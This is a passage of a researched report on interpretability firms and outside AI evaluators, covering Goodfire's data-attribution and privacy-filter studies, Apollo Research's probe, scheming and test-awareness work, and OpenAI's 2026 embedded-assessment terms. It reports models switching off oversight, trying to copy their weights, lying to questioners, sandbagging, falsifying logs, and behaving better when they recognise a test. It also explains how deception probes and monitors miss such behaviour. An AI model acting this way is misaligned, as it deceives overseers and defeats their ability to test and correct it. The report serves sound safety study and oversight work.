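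Goodfire argues that a language model reading the data could only guess what another model would learn from it, but Bhalla and colleagues didn't test this. Rosser and Lee ran a similar test in an outside study of Olmo's training, *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They removed the examples that various methods identified as causing a behaviour, retrained the model and compared the result with removing the same number at random. For most of the seven behaviours they studied, with refusal the exception, no method did better than random removal. Even deleting all the bold type from the training texts didn't reduce the model's use of bold.

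They also tested each method on data where the right answer was known. They took 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misbehave in other areas too, mixed them with 6,000 harmless examples, and had each method choose 6,000 to remove.

| Method | Risky examples among those removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.9% |
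| EK-FAC (gradients) | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activations, based on earlier Goodfire work | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model reading the text | 5,837 | 0.0% |

The method that didn't look inside the model performed best, though probes used much less compute. Rosser and Lee's study differs from Goodfire's in using an earlier stage of training, a small sample of the data, and filtering instead of changed rewards. Others could repeat Goodfire's study exactly, because Ai2's data are public and Goodfire has put its groups of examples and features online for anyone to browse.

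### Rakuten's privacy filter

Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages before its AI agents processed them. It didn't want to train on its customers' real data, so a filter trained on invented messages had to work on real ones, in English and Japanese.

Goodfire's filter for personal data runs each message through a second, small model, Llama 3.1 8B. A sparse autoencoder turns the model's activations into features, and a classifier uses these features to label every token. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports an F1 score of 96% for the filter. This score combines the share of personal data that a filter finds with the share of its detections that are correct. Prompting the same Llama model to find the data scored 51%. GPT-5 Mini did about as well as the filter at 10 times the cost, and Claude Opus 4.1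 at 500 times the cost.

Goodfire also tested a competitor that used no interpretability, a smaller language model called DeBERTa that the team had fine-tuned on the invented messages. DeBERTa found as many complete items of personal data as Goodfire's filter, and more when partial matches counted. It is probably also cheaper to run because it is smaller. In favour of its own filter, Goodfire argues that a customer can add another small classifier for each new rule without retraining anything. This could matter to a company with dozens of rules, but the published comparison covers only one task.

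Staff from both companies wrote the study. Goodfire had no access to Rakuten's production data, so Rakuten presumably ran the final test. Outsiders can't repeat it because the messages are private. The best evidence for the filter may be that Rakuten put it into use when it already had the DeBERTa results. But the accuracy figures predate that decision, so they don't show how much personal data the filter has missed since.

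### Why the published cases look good

Prima Mente wants its blood test to attract interest, Ai2 wants to show that open data are useful, and Rakuten's managers would rather announce a success than admit they wasted money. Goodfire needs new customers. If its tools helped in three projects out of ten, the public would probably read only about those three.

Goodfire's marketing also tends to make stronger claims than its research posts. The research post on Alzheimer's calls the work an early proof of concept, while Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* calls it the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering such a model. The same page advertises the 58% cut in hallucinations without mentioning how much of it depends on the probes. The low end of the reported saving at Rakuten is 10 times in the research post and 15 times in Goodfire's customer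 story. The technical accounts are much more candid and disclose most of the weaknesses described here.

A fair test of Silico would compare two equally skilled teams with the same models and budget, one using Silico and the other using free tools, language-model judges and ordinary testing. Someone independent would plant the faults, keep the answers secret and include a few models with no fault to count false alarms. The organisers would promise in advance to publish the result whichever team won.

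To test the Alzheimer's finding, an outside laboratory would need to apply the same 11 measures, unchanged, to several hundred new people without knowing their diagnoses. Rakuten could run the cheapest test by sending the same sample of live messages through both its filter and DeBERTa, then having staff check for missed personal data without knowing which system produced which output.

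## Apollo Research: interpretability alongside outside testing of models

Apollo Research started in London in May 2023 to find out whether models deceive the people who oversee them. A language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual until the test ends. Apollo set up one team to test what models do and another to study what happens inside them. Two years later, the leader of the second team and two of his colleagues had moved to Goodfire.

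### Why Apollo wanted two teams

In its founding announcement, Apollo Research (2023) described the danger as a model that seems to share its developers' goals, doesn't, and hides this from them. Behavioural tests have an obvious weakness against such a model. Suppose it misbehaves in a share m of the situations it takes to be real, recognises a share s of the tests, and always behaves well in those. Testers will then see

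observed misbehaviour = (1 − s) × m

If m is 30% and the model recognises a fifth of the tests, it misbehaves in 24% of all tests. If it recognises nine-tenths, it misbehaves in 3%. A much safer model that misbehaves 3% of the time and never recognises a test gives the same result. Running more tests of the same kind would measure the 3% more precisely but wouldn't distinguish the two models.

A model's activations might reveal that it recognises a test or considers its own answer false, if it represents this information in a form that researchers can read. In *Apollo Research is hiring evals and interpretability*, a job notice from August 2023, Apollo argued that combining behavioural and internal evidence gives stronger assurance than behaviour alone. But in the LessWrong version of *Announcing Apollo Research*, it acknowledged that interpretability didn't yet work well enough on the best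 models. It therefore divided the work between two teams and planned to combine their methods later.

At first Apollo treated the teams as equals. In its 2023 funding application, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, Apollo asked for about $600,000 to hire one person for each team and one to work across both. It also raised the possibility that evaluations could become a profitable business, but made no such suggestion about interpretability.

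### The first year

The evaluations team produced results quickly. For the UK's AI Safety Summit in autumn 2023, it built a demonstration in which a language model under pressure deceived its users. It then tested OpenAI's fine-tuning service before it launched and built deception tests under contract for the UK's AI Safety Institute.

The interpretability team had a harder start, according to Apollo Research's (2024) review of its first year. The team published nothing for six months because it feared its findings would help developers build more capable models. Apollo later judged that the lack of outside feedback had done more harm than it expected. The team also tried to invent a new theory of interpretability and a matching technique in about nine months. It moved to large models before it was sure the technique worked on toy models, and the results were mostly negative. It then spent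 six months on toy networks with its next idea, parameter decomposition.

### Probes for deception

Apollo came closest to combining its interpretability research and its model testing in a study of *linear probes*, which compute a weighted sum of a model's activations, using learned weights, and flag a response as deceptive if the sum is above a chosen threshold. A probe may instead learn to detect something that accompanies deception in its training examples, such as a certain subject or tone. Apollo particularly wanted to know whether simple probes would still work on agents in more realistic tasks.

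In December 2024, Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) reported a preliminary finding that probes could serve as one layer of defence among several but were "not reliable enough on their own". Apollo published the study on 6 February 2025, according to *Apollo Research (org)*, a dated list of its forum posts.

A hypothetical example shows why a fairly accurate probe may still not be enough. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of honest responses. In a million responses, the probe would catch 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise 9,999 false alarms, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false. A developer could remove most of the false alarms by having a slower, more accurate monitor check every flagged response, but the ten deceptive responses the probe missed would need a separate safeguard.

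Apollo planned this work around open models because probing requires access to a model's activations. Its evaluations team mostly tested closed models for the labs, so the evaluations and interpretability teams could rarely examine the same model.

### Tests of scheming

Also in December 2024, Apollo published tests for scheming in six leading models. In these tests, a model receives a goal and then discovers an obstacle, such as overseers who want something else. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that several of the models could scheme when their instructions strongly pushed them to pursue the goal. Apollo later named five: OpenAI's o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Apollo saw models switch off oversight, try to copy their own weights elsewhere, and stick to a lie through several rounds of questioning.

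Because the tests pushed the models strongly, they measured the ability to scheme, not how often models scheme in ordinary use. Apollo had proposed three ways for a developer to argue that scheming won't cause a disaster: the model can't reason well enough to scheme, it can't do serious harm by scheming, or other safeguards would contain it. After these tests, Apollo concluded that developers could no longer rely on the first argument in general. It recommended monitoring the written reasoning of the most capable models.

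Apollo lists 16 assessments from August 2024 to July 2026 for developers' *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models. Twelve were for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. The table shows some of them.

| Date | Model | Apollo's main finding |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenAI o1 | Capable of basic scheming, and used it as a strategy |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (early version) | More strategic deception than any model Apollo had studied before |
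| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Deliberate underperformance and strong awareness of being tested |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Near-perfect scores on tests of the ability to sabotage AI research, above human baselines |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | None, because Apollo declined to give a formal assessment |
| May 2026 | Meta's Muse Spark | The highest rate of test awareness Apollo had seen |
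| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | No evidence of substantially higher risk than the models it was compared with |

The rates in such tests depend a good deal on the set-up. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 sometimes gave auditors false measurements or broke an explicit promise not to use forbidden tools. It did so less often than o3, but the goal in its instructions significantly affected how much it deceived. In the post *Scheming evals mislead in both directions*, outside researchers who followed up on Apollo's work warn against reporting a single figure for scheming. They found that low-cost automatic measures made errors that didn't average out and were found only when a person read the transcripts.

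Apollo's founding plan was to break deception into component abilities and test each of them. It later published a comparison of these "precursor" tests with its later tests of scheming itself, and found that the precursor results had only limited power to predict the scheming results.

### Training against covert actions

In early 2025, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, first saw a model remark unprompted that it might be in a test. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did this in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases, he recalls in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025). By September, when Apollo and OpenAI published a joint study of training against scheming, the problem was large enough to affect how they could interpret the results.

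The study used *deliberative alignment*, which teaches a model to reason about written rules before it acts, to reduce covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding a failure. The training reduced these actions significantly but didn't eliminate them. It also made the models at least twice as likely to mention that they were being tested, even though the researchers had removed every example with such remarks from the training data.

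To find out whether this awareness changed o3's behaviour, the researchers edited its written reasoning. In some runs, they deleted o3's remarks that it might be in a test and let it continue. In others, which had no such remarks, they inserted some from other transcripts. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) gives the results.

| Change to the reasoning | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
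|---|---|---|
| Remarks about being tested removed | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Remarks about being tested inserted | 24.5% | 18.6% |

Removing the remarks nearly doubled the rate, to about the level of the runs that had never contained any. Inserting them lowered the rate by a quarter, only about half the difference between runs with and without them. The awareness therefore affects behaviour, but it isn't the only influence. Hobbhahn suggests that o3's goals may be muddled, or that deleting the visible remarks leaves some hidden awareness behind.

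These figures also give a rough idea of how much test awareness could have made the training look more effective than it was. Suppose the model mentions the test in a fifth of runs before training and two-fifths afterwards, and takes covert actions in 13.2% of the runs where it mentions the test and 24.5% of the rest. The overall rate would fall from 22.2% to 20.0% even if training changed nothing else. Visible awareness could thus explain a small improvement, but a large one would have to come from better behaviour or from awareness that the model doesn't write down, and the transcripts can't show which.

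Hobbhahn now thinks evaluations provide "much lower signal". If 20% of a model's runs mention the test, researchers don't know how far to trust the other 80%. Tests also take longer to build, because they have to look realistic to the model, and models are wrong about many things. In one of Apollo's tests, a model from OpenAI's o4-mini series would not treat o4 or o5 as real, so the team had to rewrite the scenario.

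### Where test awareness comes from

In 2026 Apollo put more effort into finding out how these habits arise in training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), published on OpenAI's alignment blog, looked at an early part of o3's reinforcement learning, which came before any safety training and was meant only to improve the model's abilities. Bronson Schoen works at Apollo and Jenny Nitishinskaya at OpenAI, so Apollo got a view of training that outsiders rarely get.

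The share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6% over this period, although none of the training tasks were about alignment. The researchers also measured a wider category they call *metagaming*, meaning any reasoning about grading or oversight that goes beyond the scenario itself. In one test, the model reasoned about whether a "hidden evaluation" would catch it changing its answers. Metagaming became more common in tests of ability too. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, since metagaming also rose in a scenario where reasoning length stayed about the same.

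The model's incentives also mattered. In one test, the researchers told the model that scoring above a certain threshold would stop its deployment, and its reasoning about the evaluation became much more common over training. There was no such increase when they told it that scoring below the threshold would stop deployment, which gave it no reason to underperform.

OpenAI then completed the rest of o3's training, including alignment training. The study compares the model before that stage with the released version.

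| Test | Metagaming, before → after | Misaligned actions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | – |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberate underperformance | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The log test looks like a success, but the model may have learned either to keep an honest log for good reasons or to reason about its graders without writing this down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still trying to determine which. Metagaming was rare in real use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal OpenAI conversations with Codex and 0.03% of sampled model turns in ChatGPT.

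In July, Apollo and OpenAI followed this with *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They asked whether recent models misbehave less because they are better aligned or because they have become better at doing whatever they think their grader rewards. According to Apollo, the main finding is that the reinforcement learning OpenAI uses for its products increases reward-seeking. OpenAI carried out most of the training for the study, so an outside evaluator could hardly have done this work without a partner lab.

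By then Apollo had changed its priorities. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) ranks evaluations second, behind what Apollo calls the science of scheming, because tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do. According to Apollo Research, Hobbhahn told the US Senate in September that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse.

### Asking for activations again

Apollo's answer to test awareness is close to its original plan. In May 2026, Apollo and AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI, argued that evaluators should assume every model knows it is being tested, and that they need the model's activations to correct for this. Their best evidence comes from Anthropic. Claude Mythos Preview mentioned being tested in 0.8% of cases, but Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5% using probes and a tool that puts activations into words. Anthropic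 later found such signs in 16% of cases using its natural language autoencoders, although the model never mentioned a test.

These percentages depend on tools that make mistakes, and nobody has a list of the cases in which Mythos really was aware. Anthropic has stronger evidence. When its researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to be able to test versions of a model in which the developer has reduced test awareness. It also argues that training can hide written reasoning more easily than activations. That may be true of ordinary training, but in the experiments by Wong's team, activations shifted when training penalised the model for setting off a probe.

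Apollo now does little that meets the strict definition of white-box work. Editing o3's reasoning required more access than the public has, but not access to activations. Apollo's commercial monitor, Watcher, evaluates agents by their actions. When Apollo argues for deeper access, all the activation-based results it cites are Anthropic's.

### How the interpretability researchers left

In December 2024, Apollo was still planning to expand its interpretability team. It said in an update to donors that most research in the field followed directions chosen by the frontier labs, and that an organisation outside the labs should look for flaws in interpretability methods and improve those methods. Apollo wanted to become that organisation and was seeking a large funder. Lee Sharkey, who led the team, signed the update as chief strategy officer.

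In *41*, a 3 June 2025 episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Filan (2025) introduced Sharkey as a Goodfire researcher who had recently left Apollo. Sharkey explained why he left in The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*. He and his colleagues had decided that Apollo should "double down" on evaluations, which left his team "a bit in the lurch". He says everyone agreed with the decision. He, Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq went to Goodfire to continue their work, and he stayed somewhat involved with Apollo.

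Sharkey had already introduced two of Goodfire's founders, Tom McGrath and Eric Ho, to each other, and McGrath was an official adviser to Apollo by April 2024. Sharkey recalls making the introduction perhaps six months before the decision about his team. Goodfire was founded in June 2024, so his estimate would put the decision no later than that December, when Apollo was telling donors it wanted a larger team. That estimate was loose, and the decision more likely came in the first months of 2025.

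At least one person who had worked on interpretability stayed at Apollo. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, one of Apollo's authors on *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, is listed as Nix Goldowsky-Dill on the evaluations team in an Apollo job advert from autumn 2025, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*. The advert also includes the line "We are not hiring for interpretability roles."

### A failed pairing or a division of labour

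Fundamental research and paid testing may work on different timescales. Between December 2024 and May 2025, when the interpretability team probably broke up, Apollo contributed to the system cards for o1, GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini, and the Claude 4 models. Labs need test results before they release a model, and they won't wait for a new theory. After Apollo's first two years, parameter decomposition had worked only on toy networks. Evaluations also brought in contracts from governments and labs, while analysis of toy networks was unlikely to attract paying clients.

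Goodfire also has customers and deadlines, yet it has supported the same slow research, so the more important difference was probably money. At the end of 2024, Apollo had enough for about nine months and was still seeking donors to commit a million dollars or more every year. Its leaders complained that fundraising took up much of their time and that they couldn't pay competitive salaries. Goodfire announced its $50 million funding round in April 2025. Sharkey agreed completely when the interviewer suggested that private money for computing could make a big difference to the research.

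On a more favourable view, pairing interpretability with evaluations worked, and the two groups then specialised. Apollo gave Sharkey's group two years to develop a method that can now be run on a small language model, and Apollo's evaluations became a regular part of OpenAI's releases. Both groups probably have more resources apart than they would have had together, and in that sense the split helped the field.

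But Apollo had specifically promised a set of tests that would combine behaviour and activations. Its summaries of the 16 assessments describe only what models did, could do or wrote in their reasoning. The deception probes showed that reading activations could add something, but Apollo could not regularly try this on the closed models it was testing, so the combination never had a proper trial. When OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside the company in November 2026, Apollo hadn't had a dedicated interpretability team for more than a year.

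## The terms of the 2026 assessments inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from Apollo, Goodfire, Transluce and the evaluator METR would work inside the company as assessors. Transluce is taking no payment for a six-week pilot and has promised a public report. Apollo is sending six people for four months and plans two reports. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

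### From approval letters to public pledges

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the earlier arrangement. Outside testers signed non-disclosure agreements and could publish only after OpenAI had approved the text. Excerpts from the contracts show that the testers' results and the contract terms counted as confidential. OpenAI offered to pay every tester, though some declined, and said payment never depended on the results. As late as June 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

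The labs promised evaluators more access in September, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators and give them the same access as employees. On 12 September, Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

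Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the attack as a problem that testing only the finished model would have missed. A misaligned model could also do serious harm while only the developer's staff are using it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model runs, which nobody can find out by asking the model questions.

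By 22 September, OpenAI had published four priority areas and seven principles for safety assessments, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it. A week later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the labs' decisions.

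### Three agreements compared

The terms in the table come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and statements by OpenAI and Apollo that the commentator Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | Transluce | Apollo Research | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | What can a model's internals reveal about problems in training? |
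| Staff and duration | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Six people for four months | Interpretability researchers |
| Access | A few models, at least one of them internal-only; unedited written reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, approved staff | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own platform |
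| Payment | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Unclear | Unclear |
| Main audience | The public and OpenAI | The public | OpenAI's researchers |
| Right to publish | One report, without results on internal-only models | Two reports, with limits on what employees say | Findings "as the collaboration progresses" |
| Redactions | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | – |
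| Disputes | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee | OpenAI's general procedure | OpenAI's general procedure |

Apollo's assignment takes up about a sixth of its staff and amounts to two years of one person's work. OpenAI has framed it as four claims to check: training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' controls, strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, models haven't tried it during internal use, and OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. This is close to Apollo's September proposal that evaluators should try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims.

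The third claim is a good example of why the scope matters. A single clear case would disprove it, but clean records prove little. Suppose a model attempts subversion in one of every 100,000 sessions, and Apollo checks 10,000 sessions at random. The chance that the sample contains no attempt is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 90%

even if Apollo would recognise every attempt it saw. Apollo also gets access to behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged, which should make its search far more efficient than random sampling. But it will still miss attempts that the monitors missed, unless it can look through enough of the unflagged records.

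Transluce has the narrower task of reviewing tests that OpenAI has already built, and it can run some of its own tests and tools on the models it receives. It may ask for more access during the six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who take part, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

These terms may not give Apollo or Transluce white-box access in the strict sense. Apollo argued in May that evaluators need a model's activations to correct for test awareness. It will now receive training checkpoints, but it is unclear whether its staff may read the activations or only prompt the models. Transluce will see a model's full written reasoning, which ordinary users don't, but that is still text. Goodfire is the only one of the three whose stated task is to analyse what happens inside the network.

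### What Goodfire is doing for OpenAI

OpenAI lists Goodfire as one of its four assessors, but the objective of Goodfire's work is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", and OpenAI's researchers will use the results to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz thought this looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work", though he was pleased that OpenAI would get more help with interpretability.

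His description seems right. A consultant who finds a fault tells the client, who decides what to do about it, whereas an inspector also has to tell someone else. Goodfire has said it will publish some of what it learns, but it hasn't publicly committed to a final report, as Transluce has, or to a list of questions it couldn't answer, as Apollo has. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether Goodfire found no problems in a given month or chose not to publish them.

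Goodfire still has good reasons to do the work. If it notices a model developing an unwanted behaviour halfway through a training run, the researchers in charge of the run are best placed to fix it, and they may be more open with a contractor than with someone writing a public report about them. Goodfire would also learn whether its methods work on a frontier model, which outsiders can rarely test.

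The agreement is a change of direction for Goodfire. In February, McGrath doubted that labs would make good customers, but the company is now working for one that considered buying it.

Debugging a training run could also lead to the practice that critics of Goodfire had worried about, which is training a model on the output of interpretability detectors. The detectors should keep working if Goodfire only reports what it sees and OpenAI removes the faulty training data, but they may stop working if OpenAI penalises the model for setting them off. The most useful detail Goodfire could publish about the contract is probably whether it allows OpenAI to train on the detectors' output.

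### From a veto to redactions

Transluce and Apollo have much better publication rights than outside testers had a year earlier. Under the 2025 contracts, OpenAI could block publication by withholding approval. Transluce now has editorial control of its report, apart from the two restrictions in the table, while Apollo says OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Both can explain publicly how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions and publish many of the terms of their agreements, which were confidential under the earlier contracts.

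OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion. If Apollo found that a certain reward taught a model to hide its mistakes, it might have to publish this without describing the reward, and readers would have to trust Apollo's judgement. The 2025 contracts treated almost any non-public information about OpenAI's business, products or research as confidential. If the new definition is as wide, OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove nearly every detail, and Apollo's main protection would be its right to describe the damage done by these removals.

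Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or a record of the outage. The rule has a reasonable purpose, because an engineer can misremember, and a casual remark should be checked before it is published as a finding. But if the records were outside Apollo's agreed access and OpenAI declined to confirm the outage, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

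Transluce faces a stricter limit on internal-only models. Its staff will examine at least one, but the public report can cover only released models. This limit matters because the risks Apollo described in September include harm during internal use. Under the 2025 contracts, a model stopped being "non-public" once OpenAI released it. If the new agreement works the same way, Transluce could eventually publish its results on internal models, though perhaps long after they would have been most useful.

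The Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive Transluce's full, unredacted report, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly. This is a real safeguard because the committee is independent of the managers whose work Transluce is assessing, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance. If it sides with the managers, Transluce's only remaining option is to tell the public that OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions.

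### AEF-1 and the forum's letter

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI systems, has published a standard, AEF-1, titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Requirement 2.3 is that evaluators publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, according to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*. The standard also includes a check on evaluators' employment and requires them to disclose any ownership by a competitor of the company they are assessing (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*).

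The forum published more specific conditions for embedded work on 18 September, in a letter with more than 100 signatories. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that

- no frontier lab own or govern the evaluator;
- the evaluator have no other significant commercial business with the lab, and accept no payment that depends on its findings;
- the evaluator have full editorial control and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest;
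- the evaluator be open about its methods, findings, access and terms;
- the lab bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree.

OpenAI has met the first half of the last condition by choosing four organisations with different specialities. Whether the evaluators meet the others varies.

Transluce comes closest. It takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot, had done no paid evaluations as of early November, and has a conflict-of-interest policy written to satisfy AEF-1. It has also promised that its report will use the standard to document the conditions it worked under. But the ban on results from internal-only models is hard to reconcile with full editorial control.

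Apollo does well on openness, since it has published its limits and may go on doing so. Its independence is harder to judge. Its other work with OpenAI, on monitoring and training against scheming, gives Apollo's staff an unusually good idea of where to look, but they may end up judging training methods they helped develop. Whether this work amounts to "significant commercial business" depends on how much OpenAI pays for it.

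Goodfire is the furthest from meeting the forum's conditions. If OpenAI pays for the debugging, the assessment is itself commercial work. Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI, is also one of Goodfire's investors, which is a small complication that AEF-1 covers. This would matter more if Anthropic had any say in how Goodfire runs the project.

Bak-Coleman thinks that even full compliance with AEF-1 would prove little. He objects that the employment check leaves out recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard doesn't explicitly forbid control by a competitor. In his invented example, an evaluator is assessing a company when his sister, who works there, offers him a job at four times his salary. The evaluator also worries that he won't be invited back if he writes an unfavourable report.

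OpenAI's protocols for the assessments include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which may address some of the conflicts created by job offers. An assessor's interest in being invited back is harder to address. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 with "broader and deeper" access, but they haven't settled the details, so Transluce could lose that opportunity if OpenAI dislikes its report. This isn't evidence that Transluce will soften its findings, and doing so would be embarrassing given its public commitments. But a conflict-of-interest policy can't remove the incentive as long as the lab chooses its own inspectors.

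### How far the access falls short

Transluce said its access was "not comparable" to that of an employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes of the assessments were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all. Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial.

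Von Arx also pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. These restrictions matter because an outsider may not know what to ask for. A list of documents shows Apollo what OpenAI considers relevant, but an employee or an old Slack discussion might reveal a problem that the documents don't mention.

Apollo agrees with much of this. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo had said the terms didn't meet its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation. On 4 December, EconoTimes quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. If Meinke is right about the scope, the pilot can't support general claims about OpenAI's models,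 however well Apollo does the work.

In response, OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can seek formal statements about things they have heard informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance for frontier models, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims.

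Security is a good reason for some of the limits. Each additional person with access to a model's parameters makes theft or tampering a little more likely, and training data and methods are valuable to competitors. Security is a weaker reason to restrict conversations with people OpenAI has already screened, who work on its premises and are bound by confidentiality. OpenAI could have let them talk freely and relied on its right to redact the report.

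"Employee-like" is also a loose term, since employees of a large company don't usually see everything either, though they can normally ask a colleague for information they need for a project. Mowshowitz welcomed the assessments, which OpenAI had arranged voluntarily, but insisted that they didn't fulfil Altman's pledge. OpenAI had presented them as meeting its commitments under a different agreement, the White House Accord, and hadn't mentioned the pledge. Mowshowitz feared that the company was retreating from the pledge but hoped that the pilot would be a step towards it.

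Transluce's six-week assessment runs until about mid-January 2027, and Apollo's four-month assessment until at least mid-March. Transluce has promised to publish what extra access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. That record would show whether OpenAI's limits were a cautious starting point, as the company suggests, or stayed in place even when an assessor had a specific reason to look further.

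## Lab investment and donations: how independent are the organisations?

Two of the assessors OpenAI chose in November 2026, Goodfire and Transluce, have financial ties to Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Anthropic employees supplied almost a third of Transluce's revenue that year. Some OpenAI employees also gave money to Transluce, and OpenAI's leaders talked to Goodfire about buying the company.

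### Five meanings of independence

People who call an evaluator independent may be thinking of any of five things:

- **Ownership:** who holds shares, sits on the board and would profit from a sale
- **Income:** who pays or donates, and how much the organisation would lose if they stopped
- **Access:** who decides whether it may examine a model
- **Publication:** who can cut, delay or block a report
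- **Staff:** where its people used to work, and where they may want to work next

| | Goodfire | Transluce | Apollo Research | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Founders and investors, including Anthropic from 2025 | No owners | Shareholders; one of three board seats is for a director independent of investors | No owners |
| Income | Investment and customers; unclear whether OpenAI pays | Donations, 38% of them in 2025 from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI | Investment, grants and customers, including labs; proportions unknown | Grants, donations and free computing; proportions unknown |
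| Access | Customers and OpenAI, for private models | OpenAI, for its current pilot | The labs, for most models it tests | Needs no permission, because it uses open models |
| Publication | Goodfire and its clients | Transluce, within OpenAI's limits | Apollo, within OpenAI's limits | EleutherAI |
| Staff | Senior researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and Apollo | Founders from Berkeley and MIT; a co-author of one report had consulted for OpenAI | A board member who used to work at OpenAI | Grew out of an online community of volunteers |

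EleutherAI looks the most independent of the four, but it does the least work on the labs' closed models. Anyone who wants to inspect those models needs the owner's permission, however sound their finances. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* makes this point about METR, which sought donors outside the usual AI safety foundations but still depends on labs voluntarily granting access to test their unreleased models.

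### Anthropic's stake in Goodfire

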